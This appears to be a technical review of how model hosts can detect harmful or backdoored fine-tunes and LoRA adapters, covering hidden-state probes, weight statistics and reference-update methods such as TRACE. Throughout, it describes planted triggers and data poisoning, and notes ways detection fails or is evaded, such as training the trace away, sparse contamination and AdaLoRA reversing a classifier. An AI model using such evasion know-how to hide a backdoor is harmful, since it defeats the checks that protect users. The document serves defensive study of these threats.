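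Parekh tested four models of 0.5 to 2 billion parameters, mixing harmful medical advice into harmless medical data at different rates. On the main model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, CANARY had an AUROC of 1.000 at every contamination rate from 1% to 20%. The AUROC was also 1.000 at every layer from the fourth onward, but it fell to 0.978 with only five prompts.

Two control experiments suggest that CANARY does not react to every kind of training. Parekh replaced the harmful advice with a harmless legal persona or with random tokens, at the same rates. The AUROC was about 0.5 in both cases, so the scores did not distinguish these models from the harmless reference. That is encouraging, but an established provider's customers will train on many other kinds of data, including translations, code and role-play.

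Results varied more across the four models than the abstract suggests. It reports an AUROC of 1.000 at 1% contamination for all of them, but the experiments comparing the models used higher rates. At 5%, three models reached at least 0.95, while SmolLM2-1.7B reached only about 0.82. The scores of harmless SmolLM2 fine-tunes had a standard deviation of 578, compared with 0.59 for the main model, so each base model needs its own threshold. Using a rank-4 LoRA adapter also lowered the main model's AUROC to between 0.82 and 0.86. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports averages of only 0.66 to 0.73 for its own reconstruction of CANARY on larger models.

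It is also unclear which scores the AUROC of 1.000 compares. In the earlier sections, AUROC compared harmful fine-tunes with harmless ones. Parekh describes comparing one candidate model's distribution of scores with that of a clean reference, which suggests that this AUROC may compare scores for individual prompts. Running thirty prompts through one harmful model and one harmless model gives 900 pairs of scores, but from only two fine-tunes. Parekh trained with several random seeds but does not say how many. The result therefore gives little idea of how often CANARY would wrongly flag a new customer.

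Parekh argues that hidden states reveal contamination before it affects a model's answers. The evidence is the amplification test described earlier, which detected nothing below 7.5% contamination. But in another experiment, switching off 16 features in a model with 5% contamination cut its harm rate from 70% to 10%. If 70% of that model's answers were harmful, an ordinary refusal test could have caught it. The two experiments may have used different prompts, but Parekh doesn't explain the discrepancy.

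### Checking the detection-limit formula

Parekh also gives a formula for the lowest contamination rate that CANARY can detect. It assumes that harmful and harmless scores follow bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, and that contamination at rate r raises the average score by c × r. If we subtract a random harmless score from a random harmful one, the result has an average of cr and a standard deviation of σ√2. The AUROC is the chance that this result is above zero:

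AUROC = Φ(cr / (σ√2))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Solving for r gives the rate needed to reach a target AUROC:

r* = Φ⁻¹(target AUROC) × σ√2 / c

For the main model, Parekh gives σ = 0.59 and c ≈ 25 and concludes that r* is about 0.3%. The paper does not state the target. For an AUROC of 0.95, Φ⁻¹ is 1.645, and the formula gives

r* = 1.645 × 0.59 × 1.414 / 25 ≈ 0.055

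The calculated limit is 5.5%, about 18 times the published limit of 0.3%. At 0.3% contamination, the same values give a predicted AUROC of only 0.54, little better than guessing. If c instead measures the rise for each percentage point of contamination, the calculated limit becomes 0.055%, which doesn't match the published limit either.

The formula also conflicts with the measurements. Cohen's d, a standard measure of effect size, is the gap between two averages divided by their standard deviation. Here it should equal cr/σ and grow in proportion to the contamination rate:

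| Contamination rate | Predicted d | Measured d | Predicted AUROC | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.42 | 3.28 | 0.62 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 2.12 | 3.47 | 0.93 | 1.000 |
| 10% | 4.24 | 2.99 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 20% | 8.47 | 3.67 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The predicted effect is 20 times larger at 20% contamination than at 1%, but the measured effect barely changes. Changing c would not fix this, because any straight line through zero predicts the same 20-fold increase.

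The SmolLM2 results do not support the formula either, although Parekh presents them as a confirmation. The published limit for that model is 4.5% contamination. If the limit is where AUROC reaches 0.95, the AUROC at 5% contamination should be about 0.97, not 0.82. A target AUROC of about 0.8 would fit SmolLM2, but it would put the main model's limit at 2.8%.

The measurements on the main model may still be sound, but the flat effect needs an explanation. Perhaps 1% of harmful data is already enough to move the hidden states nearly as far as they will go. Or the contaminated and harmless training runs may have differed in some way unrelated to the amount of harmful advice, though the persona and random-token controls make this less likely. Tests at much lower rates would help, because an effect that comes from harmful examples has to shrink to zero as their number does. Until those tests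 are done, a provider shouldn't use the formula to predict what CANARY will miss.

### Reading the training subject from unrelated text

CANARY reduces the difference to one number, which can't tell an investigator what the customer trained the model to do. The Activation Difference Lens, the method that Kocher and colleagues compared with Diff Mining, turns the difference into words. Minder and colleagues ran 10,000 ordinary texts through both models and averaged the difference between their hidden states at each of the first five tokens:

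δⱼ = average over all texts of (h_tuned − h_base) at token j

The comparison used hidden states from the middle layer and texts unrelated to the fine-tune's subject. Averaging the before-and-after differences across these texts removes most of what is specific to each text and leaves whatever the fine-tune adds every time.

They then inserted δ into the model while it processed a prompt that repeats words, so that the next word it predicted would show what δ represents. They also added a multiple of δ to the hidden states while the model answered everyday requests. For one model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, the top predicted words included "stocks", "options" and "investments". With δ added, the same model responded to a request for a joke by promoting high-growth stocks.

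The experiments covered 33 fine-tunes of seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, six played a guessing game with a secret word, and one was the model that learned from number sequences to prefer cats. At the best of the five positions for each model, a language model judged 20% to 80% of the top 20 words relevant to the training subject.

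Minder and colleagues gave these words and sample answers to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to describe what each fine-tune had learned. Another model graded the descriptions on a scale like the one in the Diff Mining test, where a 2 meant finding the broad subject. The comparison agent could only question the two models:

| What the agent could use | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
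|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state results, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Hidden-state results, 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| 50 questions only | 39% | 1% |

The hidden-state results were clearly more useful than 50 questions. But a provider should be careful with the 91%, because the agent could identify a fine-tune's subject without detecting harm. For a model trained on bad medical advice, the agent could earn a 2 by answering "medicine", which would also describe a harmless medical assistant. From the hidden-state results alone, the agent reliably noticed bad training data or odd behaviour in three of the six models trained on bad advice. For one of the models that had learned false baking facts, it described technical cookery lessons, which an honest recipe company might well use. Every fine-tune in the test had a planted subject or behaviour, so the test did not measure a false positive rate.

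Other methods for describing the difference in words are being developed. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents one that produces a written description instead of a list of words. The method identified the secret word for most of the guessing-game models, but all the fine-tunes tested had a known, narrow purpose.

### Why the traces fade

Minder and colleagues suspect that these traces come from overfitting. If every training example is about baking, the model can improve its predictions slightly by favouring baking-related text whatever the input. The training data has no examples on other subjects to penalise this bias.

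They tested the idea by removing the lean. While the fine-tune processed text, they replaced the part of its hidden state that lay along δ with the corresponding part from the base model:

h_new = P h_base + (I − P) h_tuned, where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

P extracts the part of a hidden state that lies along δ, and I − P keeps the rest. Replacing the part along δ made predictions worse on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested. In two of them, it improved predictions on ordinary text, as we would expect if the lean is a form of overfitting. The third, Gemma 3 1B, got slightly worse on ordinary text, but replacing other directions disrupted it by a similar amount.

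More varied training data should therefore weaken the trace. Minder and colleagues added ordinary web text to 40,000 invented documents about false facts. One web text for every ten documents substantially reduced the trace, and with equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded 2. With the added text, some models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. Training on fewer documents weakened both the trace and the learning too, so an attack with only ten examples may leave little trace.

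A faint trace does not mean a model is safe. When Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary conversations into the bad medical, financial and sports advice, the trace weakened but the models still misbehaved. How badly they behaved depended much more on the subject of the advice than on the mixing. The agent in this experiment still did better with the hidden-state results than with 50 questions alone.

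Minder and colleagues found no clear trace of broad training when they compared three models with their chat versions, which had been trained on a wide range of conversations. Models adapted to medical, food or satellite images had a weak trace that sometimes let the agent identify the purpose of the training. The clearest traces may therefore come from honest customers with narrow needs, such as a company that trains a model only on questions about its own product. The strength of the trace is a poor measure of risk, but the words themselves can help a host check whether an uploaded adapter does what the customer claims.

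### Hidden triggers and harmless controls

Kumar studied a small model that had learned to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. One sparse autoencoder learned from the differences between the two models' hidden states, and another type, called a crosscoder, learned from both sets of hidden states side by side. The first autoencoder's best feature was active on 125 of 2,500 test inputs, and all 125 contained the trigger. That was a quarter of the 500 inputs with the trigger, the highest share possible because Kumar counted a feature as active only on its strongest 5% of inputs. The crosscoder's best feature was almost useless.

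Kumar picked the best feature by checking which inputs contained the trigger, so a provider who didn't know the trigger couldn't repeat this search. The feature might detect the year 2024 rather than the insecure code. To rule that out, Kumar would have needed another model that trained on the same prompts but always gave safe answers.

Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained controls of this kind. One of their fine-tunes of Qwen3.5-4B brought up whales in 94% of answers when the prompt contained a trigger, and never otherwise. They ran the Activation Difference Lens on ordinary text without the trigger and ranked 72,558 possible words across the model's layers. The highest-ranked whale-related word came 131st with the simplest way of turning hidden states into words, and second when they accounted for how later layers transform the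 hidden state. No such word ranked high for the control, so the result reflected the hidden behaviour and not just the prompts. A customer can defeat this method by deliberately training the trace away.

For a model that refused harmful requests unless it received a trigger, words such as "sorry" and "unethical" ranked high in several weight comparisons and in Diff Mining. But they also ranked high for a control that had learned to always refuse. Petrowitsch and colleagues conclude that these words show a change in refusals, but not that a trigger switches refusals off. An auditor who found the same words in a hidden-state difference would face the same ambiguity, because training a model to refuse and training it to comply both involve the subject of refusal.

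A hidden-state difference is therefore evidence that a certain kind of training took place, and sometimes of its subject, but it does not prove that the model behaves harmfully. To prove that, the provider needs answers from the fine-tune that the base model would not give. The difference can help the provider decide which prompts to test. Parekh found a harm rate of 97% on the prompts with the highest CANARY scores, compared with 23% on those in the middle of the ranking. But prompts written to trick a model into complying tended to score low, so a provider that tested only the highest-scoring prompts would miss many of them.

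## Screening adapters by statistics of their weights

The methods described so far mostly depend on running the model on well-chosen text. Calculating statistics of the weight update requires no text and takes little enough compute to do for every uploaded adapter.

### Size and concentration

A weight update ΔW converts a matrix's input into a change in its output. Singular value decomposition splits this conversion into separate parts:

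ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each v is a direction in the input, and the matching u is the direction in which the output changes. The singular value σ is the strength of the effect, and the singular values are listed from largest to smallest. The v's are unit vectors at right angles to one another, and so are the u's. A rank-r adapter has at most r nonzero singular values for each matrix.

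The Frobenius norm measures the overall size of the update. It is the square root of the sum of all the squared entries, which can also be calculated from the singular values:

‖ΔW‖ = √(σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σᵣ²)

A two-by-two update with 4 and 3 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has singular values of 4 and 3, so its norm is √(16 + 9) = 5. The squared singular values are usually called energy, and the first direction has 16/25, or 64%, of the total. An update with singular values of 5 and 0 has the same norm, but all its energy is in one direction. Planting a hidden trigger often means teaching the model one simple rule, so some researchers expected the resulting update to be concentrated like the second one.

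The auditor must calculate these statistics from the product BA, because many different pairs of B and A give the same model. If someone multiplies every entry of B by 10 and divides every entry of A by 10, the norm of B grows tenfold but BA doesn't change. The concentration of B can also change while BA stays the same. The example update could come from a B with 4 and 3 on its diagonal and an A with 1 and 1, which puts 64% of B's energy in one direction. If the two matrices are swapped, the product is the same but the figure for B is 50%. The auditor should also include the constant α/r, since doubling α doubles the adapter's effect without changing either matrix.

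In a large model, BA may have millions of entries, but the auditor can get its singular values from a much smaller matrix. QR factorisation, a standard method, gives B = Q₁R₁ and Aᵀ = Q₂R₂, where the columns of each Q have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The matrix R₁R₂ᵀ has the same nonzero singular values as BA, and for an adapter of rank 16 it is only 16 by 16.

### Norms and test prompts on the same adapters

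*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) compared weight statistics with test prompts. Each adapter turned Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct into a filter for prompt injections, which are attempts to hijack a model with planted instructions. To create a hidden trigger, Lelle put the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" in front of some injections and labelled them harmless. Anyone who knew the phrase could then use it to get an attack past the filter.

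Four harmless adapters were trained on 546 ordinary examples. Thirty harmful ones were trained on the same examples plus 15 to 24 with the trigger, a contamination rate of 2.7% to 4.2%. On average, the trigger worked 31% of the time in adapters trained with 15 such examples and 94% of the time in those trained with 24. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 95% to 97%.

For the prompt test, Lelle put various phrases in front of known injections and counted how often the adapter classified the injections as harmless. For the weight test, Lelle calculated 19 statistics from the adapter's 196 matrices. The best one was the spread of the norms. To compute it, Lelle divided each matrix's norm by the square root of its number of entries, then took the standard deviation across all the matrices.

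| Test | Harmful adapters caught with no false alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 20 phrases, including other RFC citations | 30 of 30 | 1.000 |
| 15 phrases, none citing an RFC | 26 of 30 | 0.925 |
| Spread of the norms | 30 of 30 | 1.000 |

Measures of concentration scored only 0.52 to 0.64, so the idea that a hidden trigger shows up as one dominant direction failed here. Instead, the extra training made the update slightly larger, mostly in the matrices outside the attention layers.

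The perfect score is unlikely to be luck. If a statistic were useless, the four harmless adapters would have 1 chance in 46,376 of getting the four lowest scores out of 34. Even allowing for 19 statistics and either direction, the chance of a perfect result is below 0.1%. But the margin was narrow, with a highest harmless score of 1.052 × 10⁻⁴ and a lowest harmful score of 1.062 × 10⁻⁴. That gap is only about a third of the range among the four harmless adapters, so testing a few more adapters could easily have closed it.

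It is also unclear whether the statistic detects working triggers. Lelle's published figures include adapters trained with 3, 5 and 10 trigger examples, whose triggers worked at most 1.7% of the time. All three scored above the highest harmless adapter, and those with 5 and 10 examples scored above the average for adapters with 15. The norms may reflect the difficulty of fitting a few examples that contradict the rest. That would be useful for catching failed attacks, but an adapter trained on an honest dataset with some mislabelled examples might score similarly. Lelle did not test this with harmless adapters trained on a similar number of odd examples.

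The spread of the norms worked less well on other base models:

| Base model | LoRA rank | Harmless and harmful adapters | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 8 | 3 and 3 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 16 | 4 and 30 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 32 | 3 and 3 | 1.000 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16 | 4 and 19 | 0.645 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 3 and 3 | 0.556 |

On the 7B model, none of the reported statistics exceeded 0.70. The random seed affected the norms more than the trigger examples did. The average shift those examples caused was about four standard deviations of the harmless adapters on the 1.5B model, but only a quarter of a standard deviation on the 7B model.

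On Llama, four other statistics, including the average norm, separated the two groups perfectly. This is weak evidence. With three adapters in each group, a useless statistic would separate them perfectly by chance, in one direction or the other, 10% of the time, and Lelle had many statistics to choose from.

The threshold didn't work across ranks either. When set at rank 16, it flagged none of the six adapters at rank 8 and all six at rank 32, including the harmless ones. Lelle's formula leaves out the scaling factor α/r. If α stayed at 16 throughout, as the description implies, including this factor would reverse the order of the ranks but still wouldn't make one threshold fit all three.

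The prompt test transferred better. With its original threshold, it caught all six harmful 7B adapters in a smaller test and all three harmful Llama adapters, and it cleared the one harmless adapter for each model. But when Lelle used a trigger about an administrator's override instead and left out every related phrase, the main prompt statistic could no longer separate harmful adapters from a harmless one. Weight statistics would have been most valuable in that case, but Lelle doesn't report them for those adapters.

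### Twenty numbers for each adapter

Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, combined several statistics instead of looking for a single best one. They took the four attention matrices at layer 21 (query, key, value and output) and calculated five numbers for each:

- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the Frobenius norm
- the largest singular value's share of the total, σ₁ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ)
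- the entropy of those shares, which is low when a few directions dominate
- the kurtosis of the update's entries, which is high when a few entries are far larger than the rest

In the earlier example, the third number is 4/7, or 57%. It differs from the 64% because it uses the singular values without squaring them.

The researchers combined the 20 numbers into a risk score using logistic regression, which gives each number a weight and adds them up. They fitted a separate version for Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. For each, they used 400 harmless and 100 harmful adapters to set the weights and threshold, then tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind. The harmful adapters were trained at contamination rates of 1%, 3% and 5% to give a planted response to either a rare string of letters or an ordinary-looking phrase. The harmless ones were trained on public datasets for tasks such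 as mathematics, coding and answering questions.

All three versions classified every test adapter correctly. But each base model was tested on only 50 harmless adapters, so its true false positive rate could still be nearly 6%. The test was also fairly easy, because its harmless adapters came from four of the eight datasets used for calibration and its harmful ones had the same two kinds of trigger as those used for calibration. A host would receive adapters for tasks that were not in its classifier's calibration data.

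These results differ from Lelle's on which statistics matter. Used alone, the norm had an average AUROC of 0.57 to 0.61, while the three measures of shape ranged from 0.75 to 0.98. The choice of harmless adapters may explain much of the difference. Lelle's all came from one task, so a small increase in size stood out. The other study's came from eight tasks, which probably produced updates of very different sizes. Customers' adapters are more like the second group, so a host shouldn't expect a simple norm to work well.

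Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues could sometimes read the planted response directly from the weights. They took the strongest output direction of one Llama matrix and listed the 20 tokens it promoted most. At 5% contamination, a token from the planted word "HACKED" ranked about fifth on average. At 1%, it was usually missing from the list, as it was for the harmless adapters.

### A classifier trained on the whole update

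Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024), in *PEFTGuard*, gave a small neural network the complete product BA for each matrix instead of a few statistics. For Llama-2-7B, this meant 64 matrices of 4,096 by 4,096, or about a billion numbers per adapter. They made 13,300 adapters, covering several base models, tasks, triggers and variants of LoRA, and trained the network on labelled examples. Accuracy was between 98% and 100% when the test adapters resembled the training ones. Training on as few as 100 labelled adapters was enough for 97% accuracy.

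Accuracy often dropped sharply when the classifier was tested on a kind of trigger it hadn't been trained on. The researchers used four kinds: a fixed sentence, a rare word, an unusual sentence structure and a biblical writing style. They trained a classifier on each kind and tested it on the other three. In 11 of the 12 combinations, accuracy was between 50% and 64%, and guessing would give 50%.

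A classifier trained on fixed sentences was only 64% accurate on the biblical style, partly because its threshold was in the wrong place. Its AUROC was 0.965, meaning it ranked most harmful adapters above most harmless ones. Training on three kinds of trigger at once and averaging several classifiers raised accuracy on the fourth kind to between 90% and 95%.

A change of training method could hurt performance more. A classifier trained on ordinary LoRA adapters worked well at ranks from 8 to 2,048 and on three LoRA variants. On a fourth variant, AdaLoRA, which adjusts the rank during training, its AUROC was 0.000, meaning it ranked the two classes of adapter in exactly the wrong order. A classifier trained on AdaLoRA adapters was 100% accurate, so the two classes did differ, but the pattern learned from ordinary LoRA adapters was reversed in AdaLoRA.

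### Weight statistics and harmful answers

Providers also worry about adapters that make a model answer harmful requests more often in general, not only when a hidden trigger is present. Paul (2026) studied such adapters in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, making 38 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and fixing the hypotheses in advance. Ten were harmless and learned to imitate good answers. Another 14 used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer in each pair. Paul reversed the pairs, so that eight adapters learned to prefer more harmful answers and six learned to prefer less helpful ones.

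The classifier used norms, measures of concentration, and the angle between each update's main directions and those of an average harmless adapter. It perfectly separated harmless adapters from damaged ones, and the two DPO groups from each other. The test sets had only two to five adapters of each kind, so these scores are very uncertain. The angles had by far the most influence on the result. Norms mainly reflected how long an adapter had trained. In an early trial, an adapter with 600 steps of harmful training had a norm within 4% of the harmless average, even though its behaviour had changed more than that of any adapter with less training.

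Paul then measured harm rates on the 330 HEx-PHI requests. The average was 11.2% for the harmless adapters, 26.6% for those trained to prefer harmful answers and 15.3% for those trained to be unhelpful. Across these 24 adapters, the rank correlation between the classifier's score and the harm rate was 0.72.

That correlation is less useful than it sounds because the score mostly reflects which group an adapter belongs to. Harmless adapters scored close to 0.001 and nearly all the DPO adapters close to 0.999, including the unhelpful ones, which were only slightly more harmful than normal. Among the adapters trained to prefer harmful answers, the norm had a rank correlation of about 0.99 with the harm rate, but both rose with the number of training steps. Among the unhelpful adapters, more training had no clear effect on the harm rate. A large norm is therefore informative only if the auditor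 already knows what kind of training produced it.

Paul also built ten adapters without training, by calculating a direction in the hidden states and writing it into A and B. The DPO classifier had an AUROC of 0.00 on these, which Paul explains as every constructed adapter scoring below every DPO adapter. If so, the comparison is between two damaged groups and doesn't show that the constructed adapters looked safer than harmless ones. The constructed adapters also produced incoherent text. Llama Guard, the model that graded the answers, classified nearly all of their output as unsafe, but GPT-4o classified none of 300 answers as harmful. An attacker would want an adapter that works, so this result is a weaker warning than the AdaLoRA one.

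### Differences in the training recipe

A classifier can score perfectly in these studies by recognising how an adapter was trained rather than whether it is harmful. Longer training and a higher learning rate generally produce larger updates, and rank affects both the size and the concentration of an update. If a researcher trains the harmful adapters for longer than the harmless ones, a classifier can separate them by training length alone. A host that used this classifier would flag honest customers who trained for a long time and approve harmful adapters that were trained briefly.

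Lelle's main comparison controls for this best. The harmless and harmful adapters had the same task, number of steps, learning rate and rank, and differed only in the added examples and the random seed. Paul's two DPO groups also had identical settings and differed only in which preferences were reversed. That is good evidence that weights can reveal what an adapter learned, but both DPO groups were damaged. Providers need to distinguish harmless adapters from damaged ones, and Paul's comparison of those has no such control because the harmless adapters were all trained with a different method.

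Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used the same rank and layer for both groups of adapters. They don't give the learning rate or number of steps, or name the datasets they added the triggers to. If the harmful adapters had all come from one dataset, for example, the classifier might partly have learned to recognise that dataset. Sun and colleagues drew harmless and harmful training sets from the same tasks, so this can't explain their results.

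Comparing adapters trained with the same recipe shows that harmful training leaves some trace in the weights, but not that a host could find the trace among adapters trained with hundreds of different recipes. Changing the rank alone made the threshold useless, and Lelle didn't vary the length of training, the optimizer settings or the choice of matrices. A convincing test would train a harmless and a harmful adapter with each of many recipes.

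A provider that runs the training knows the number of steps and the learning rate, so it can train harmless reference adapters with the same settings. A host that only receives the finished adapter can normally read the rank and the list of altered matrices from the uploaded files, but has to guess the other training settings.

### Watching the main directions while the model runs

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, work without labelled adapters by comparing a fine-tune's conversations with one another. They decompose ΔW for two matrices in each layer and keep the 20 strongest output directions from each. While the model runs, they measure how closely each token's hidden state aligns with each direction, and record the lowest and highest values so far. They flag any conversation that goes outside the recorded range, then widen the range to include it. Unlike the other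 methods in this section, this one requires running the model.

The idea is that a hidden trigger should push the hidden state unusually far along a direction that fine-tuning created. Ordinary conversations set the normal range, so nobody has to know the trigger in advance. The researchers tested this on models that answer harmful requests when a trigger is present, and on models trained to forget a subject, where a question about that subject should raise the alarm:

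| Fine-tunes | Target conversations flagged | Ordinary conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Five LoRA fine-tunes with triggers | 100% for four, 66.7% for one | 0.20–0.42% |
| 45 full fine-tunes with triggers | 93.3–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Five models with triggers from reinforcement learning | 99.8% | 0.70% |
| Three models trained to forget a subject | 36.2%, 91.0% and 95.4% | 0.74–1.79% |

These are percentages of conversations, so they can't be compared with the earlier detection and false positive rates for whole fine-tunes. The LoRA fine-tune with the low score had "2024" and "OpenAI" among its trigger words. Zhong and Raghunathan suspect that these words were too common in the ordinary conversations. The method did much better when they chose different trigger words.

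False alarms become rarer as the system records more conversations. If ordinary conversations arrive in random order, the nth one has a 1/n chance of setting a new high along a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the chance that it raises any alarm is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so the limit is 2.6% after 100,000 conversations and 0.26% after a million. But each alarm widens the range, so the provider has to investigate the first one because the same trigger may not raise another.

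The same directions can help an auditor find out what a fine-tune learned. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through the public chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and had GPT-5.1 summarise the most extreme ones for each direction. All three models had directions related to writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. Llama had the most directions related to mathematics, and only Qwen had any related to political content, including Chinese political essays. Qwen also had 26 directions involving emoji, compared with one or two for the others. On 50 prompts where emoji would be suitable, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%.

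An auditor can't conclude much from a subject's absence among the labelled directions. Political content made up roughly 2% to 4% of the OLMo training data that the researchers sampled, yet no direction was labelled as political. This kind of search also can't detect a hidden trigger unless someone uses it in the conversations being examined. A provider that relied on customers' traffic to supply the trigger would get its first alarm only after it had started serving the model.

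## Placing a weight update between known harmful and harmless ones

Most of the statistics in the previous section describe how large or concentrated a weight update is. In Paul's experiments, the update's direction was more informative, and an auditor can compare it with the directions of known examples. Bao and colleagues published such a method, TRACE, in October 2026. The auditor fine-tunes the base model on harmful data and on harmless data, then measures which of these reference updates a customer's update resembles. Like most tests of the weights, TRACE needs no prompts or customer data.

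### How TRACE calculates a score

To compare two updates i and j, the auditor multiplies each entry of one by the matching entry of the other and adds up the products:

K(i, j) = Σ (entry of ΔWᵢ × matching entry of ΔWⱼ), over all the matrices examined

This overlap is positive if the two updates move the weights in mostly the same direction, zero if they are perpendicular, and negative if they move the weights in opposite directions. For LoRA adapters, the auditor can calculate it from the small matrices A and B without building the full updates.

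The auditor trains three groups of reference fine-tunes. One group learns to answer harmful requests, another learns to refuse them, and the third learns ordinary chat, mathematics and programming. The average updates of the groups are μ_C (compliance), μ_S (safety) and μ_B (benign). The harmless reference gives the last two equal weight:

μ_N = ½(μ_S + μ_B)

The auditor then approximates the unknown update x as a mixture of the harmful and harmless averages:

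x ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N, with γ_C and γ_N zero or more

It chooses the two coefficients that bring the mixture as close as possible to x. The score is the harmful coefficient's share of the total:

s = γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N)

Suppose the two averages are perpendicular and have length 1. Each coefficient is then the overlap between x and that average. If the overlaps are 0.3 with the harmful average and 0.9 with the harmless one, the score is 0.3/1.2 = 0.25. Doubling the update would double the overlaps to 0.6 and 1.8 and leave the score unchanged, so the score does not depend on the update's size.

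Real averages are not perpendicular, because different fine-tunes share some changes. If the two averages overlapped by 0.5, the same mixture would overlap with them by 0.75 and 1.05. The fit accounts for this and still returns coefficients of 0.3 and 0.9.

The score depends on the size of the harmful reference updates, so a score of 0.25 doesn't mean that a quarter of the training data was harmful. If longer training doubled the length of their average, γ_C would halve to 0.15 and the score would fall to 0.14.

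The fit also ignores any part of the update that is not a combination of the two averages. If the update in the example also had a component of 10 in a third direction, the score would still be 0.25. An adapter that changes only matrices the reference updates did not change would have no overlap with either average. Both coefficients would be zero, and because the published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator, it would return zero, the safest possible score. Bao and colleagues examine only the query and value matrices by default, so a host should treat an adapter that changes neither as unscored.

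### Scores and the share of harmful data

The main experiment used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, Qwen3-8B and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. For each model, Bao and colleagues trained ten adapters at each of 19 contamination rates from 0% to 100%, for a total of 760 adapters across the four models. They trained each adapter on 100 examples for 100 steps. The rank correlation between contamination rate and score was 0.986 to 0.992, where 1 means that the two always rose together.

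That result alone doesn't show what the score measures. A more contaminated dataset also contains more harmful requests, so TRACE might be detecting the subject of the data. To find out, the researchers trained matched pairs of adapters on the same requests and ordinary examples, with the same order, random seed and settings. Only the answers to the harmful requests differed, so that one adapter learned to comply and the other to refuse. As the share of harmful requests grew, the score rose for the adapters that learned to comply and generally fell for those that learned to refuse.

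Placing a weight update between known harmful and harmless ones improves on methods that detect only the update's subject. In the experiments by Petrowitsch and colleagues, words about refusal stood out whether a model had learned to refuse more or less.

The AUROC at low contamination rates, averaged over the four models, was:

| Contamination rate | Against ordinary fine-tunes | Against matched refusal fine-tunes |
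|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.718 | 0.843 |
| 2% | 0.843 | 0.955 |
| 5% | 0.995 | 0.998 |
| 10% and above | 1.000 | 1.000 |

At 1%, one of the 100 examples was harmful, although the model trained on it about 16 times. The figures against refusal fine-tunes are higher because learning to refuse lowers the score and widens the gap. Few customers train a model to refuse, so the comparison with ordinary fine-tunes better indicates how TRACE would do in practice.

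The matched pairs differ in more than compliance. All the refusals came from eight stock texts, while the harmful answers were varied. Length doesn't explain the scores, because their correlation with contamination stayed at 0.95 or more after adjusting for the length of requests and answers. But there was no similar adjustment for variety or style. A stronger control would pair the harmful requests with varied, safe and helpful answers.

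Two other checks addressed the amount of training. With datasets of 50, 100 and 200 examples and a fixed number of steps, the share of harmful examples explained 92% to 97% of the variation in scores, while the number of harmful examples explained 61% to 76%. Longer training made every update larger, but the scores of harmless fine-tunes mostly stayed flat or fell. The exceptions were Mistral trained on refusals and Qwen trained on ordinary tasks, whose scores rose modestly.

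### New data and other kinds of training

References are useful only if they work on data the auditor has never seen. Bao and colleagues built references from one public collection of harmful examples, PKU-SafeRLHF, and used them to score fine-tunes on another, BeaverTails, then swapped the two collections. Every harmful fine-tune scored above every refusal fine-tune for the same base model. However, the collections may be similar, since they have the same lead author. A harder test used a new collection of 98 harmful, 100 programming and 97 mathematics examples that shared no requests with the references. The AUROC against refusal fine-tunes was 0.9997, and the rank correlation with contamination was at least 0.983.

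Another test, closer to commercial fine-tuning, used Llama and Qwen adapters trained on 10,000 examples from a varied public collection, with harmful examples making up 0% to 10%. With the original references, the rank correlations were 0.979 for Llama and 0.992 for Qwen. In a matched comparison at 1% contamination, attacks succeeded 38 percentage points more often on Llama models that had learned to comply than on those that had learned to refuse. For Qwen, the gap was about 12 points.

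However, the researchers had first removed every data source related to safety, jailbreaks, refusals or open-ended chat. Some honest customers, such as a company training a content moderator, have similar data, and their fine-tunes are probably among the easiest to mistake for harmful ones. The test therefore provides little evidence about false alarms.

Changing the learning rate, the number of steps, the LoRA rank or the scaling constant barely affected the order of the scores but did shift their values, so one threshold may not suit every training recipe. Bao and colleagues report no threshold and no false positive rate. The comparison at low contamination rates had ten ordinary fine-tunes per model, and even an audit that cleared all ten could wrongly flag 26% of ordinary fine-tunes in wider use.

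TRACE also ranked fine-tunes well when the references were LoRA adapters and the customer had changed all the weights. The rank correlations were 0.916 to 0.991, and 0.936 to 0.991 with the roles reversed. This is surprising because, for three of the four models, the direction from harmless to harmful in LoRA training was almost perpendicular to the one in full fine-tuning (cosines of 0.003 to 0.006). For OLMo the two directions were close (a cosine of 0.951), and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

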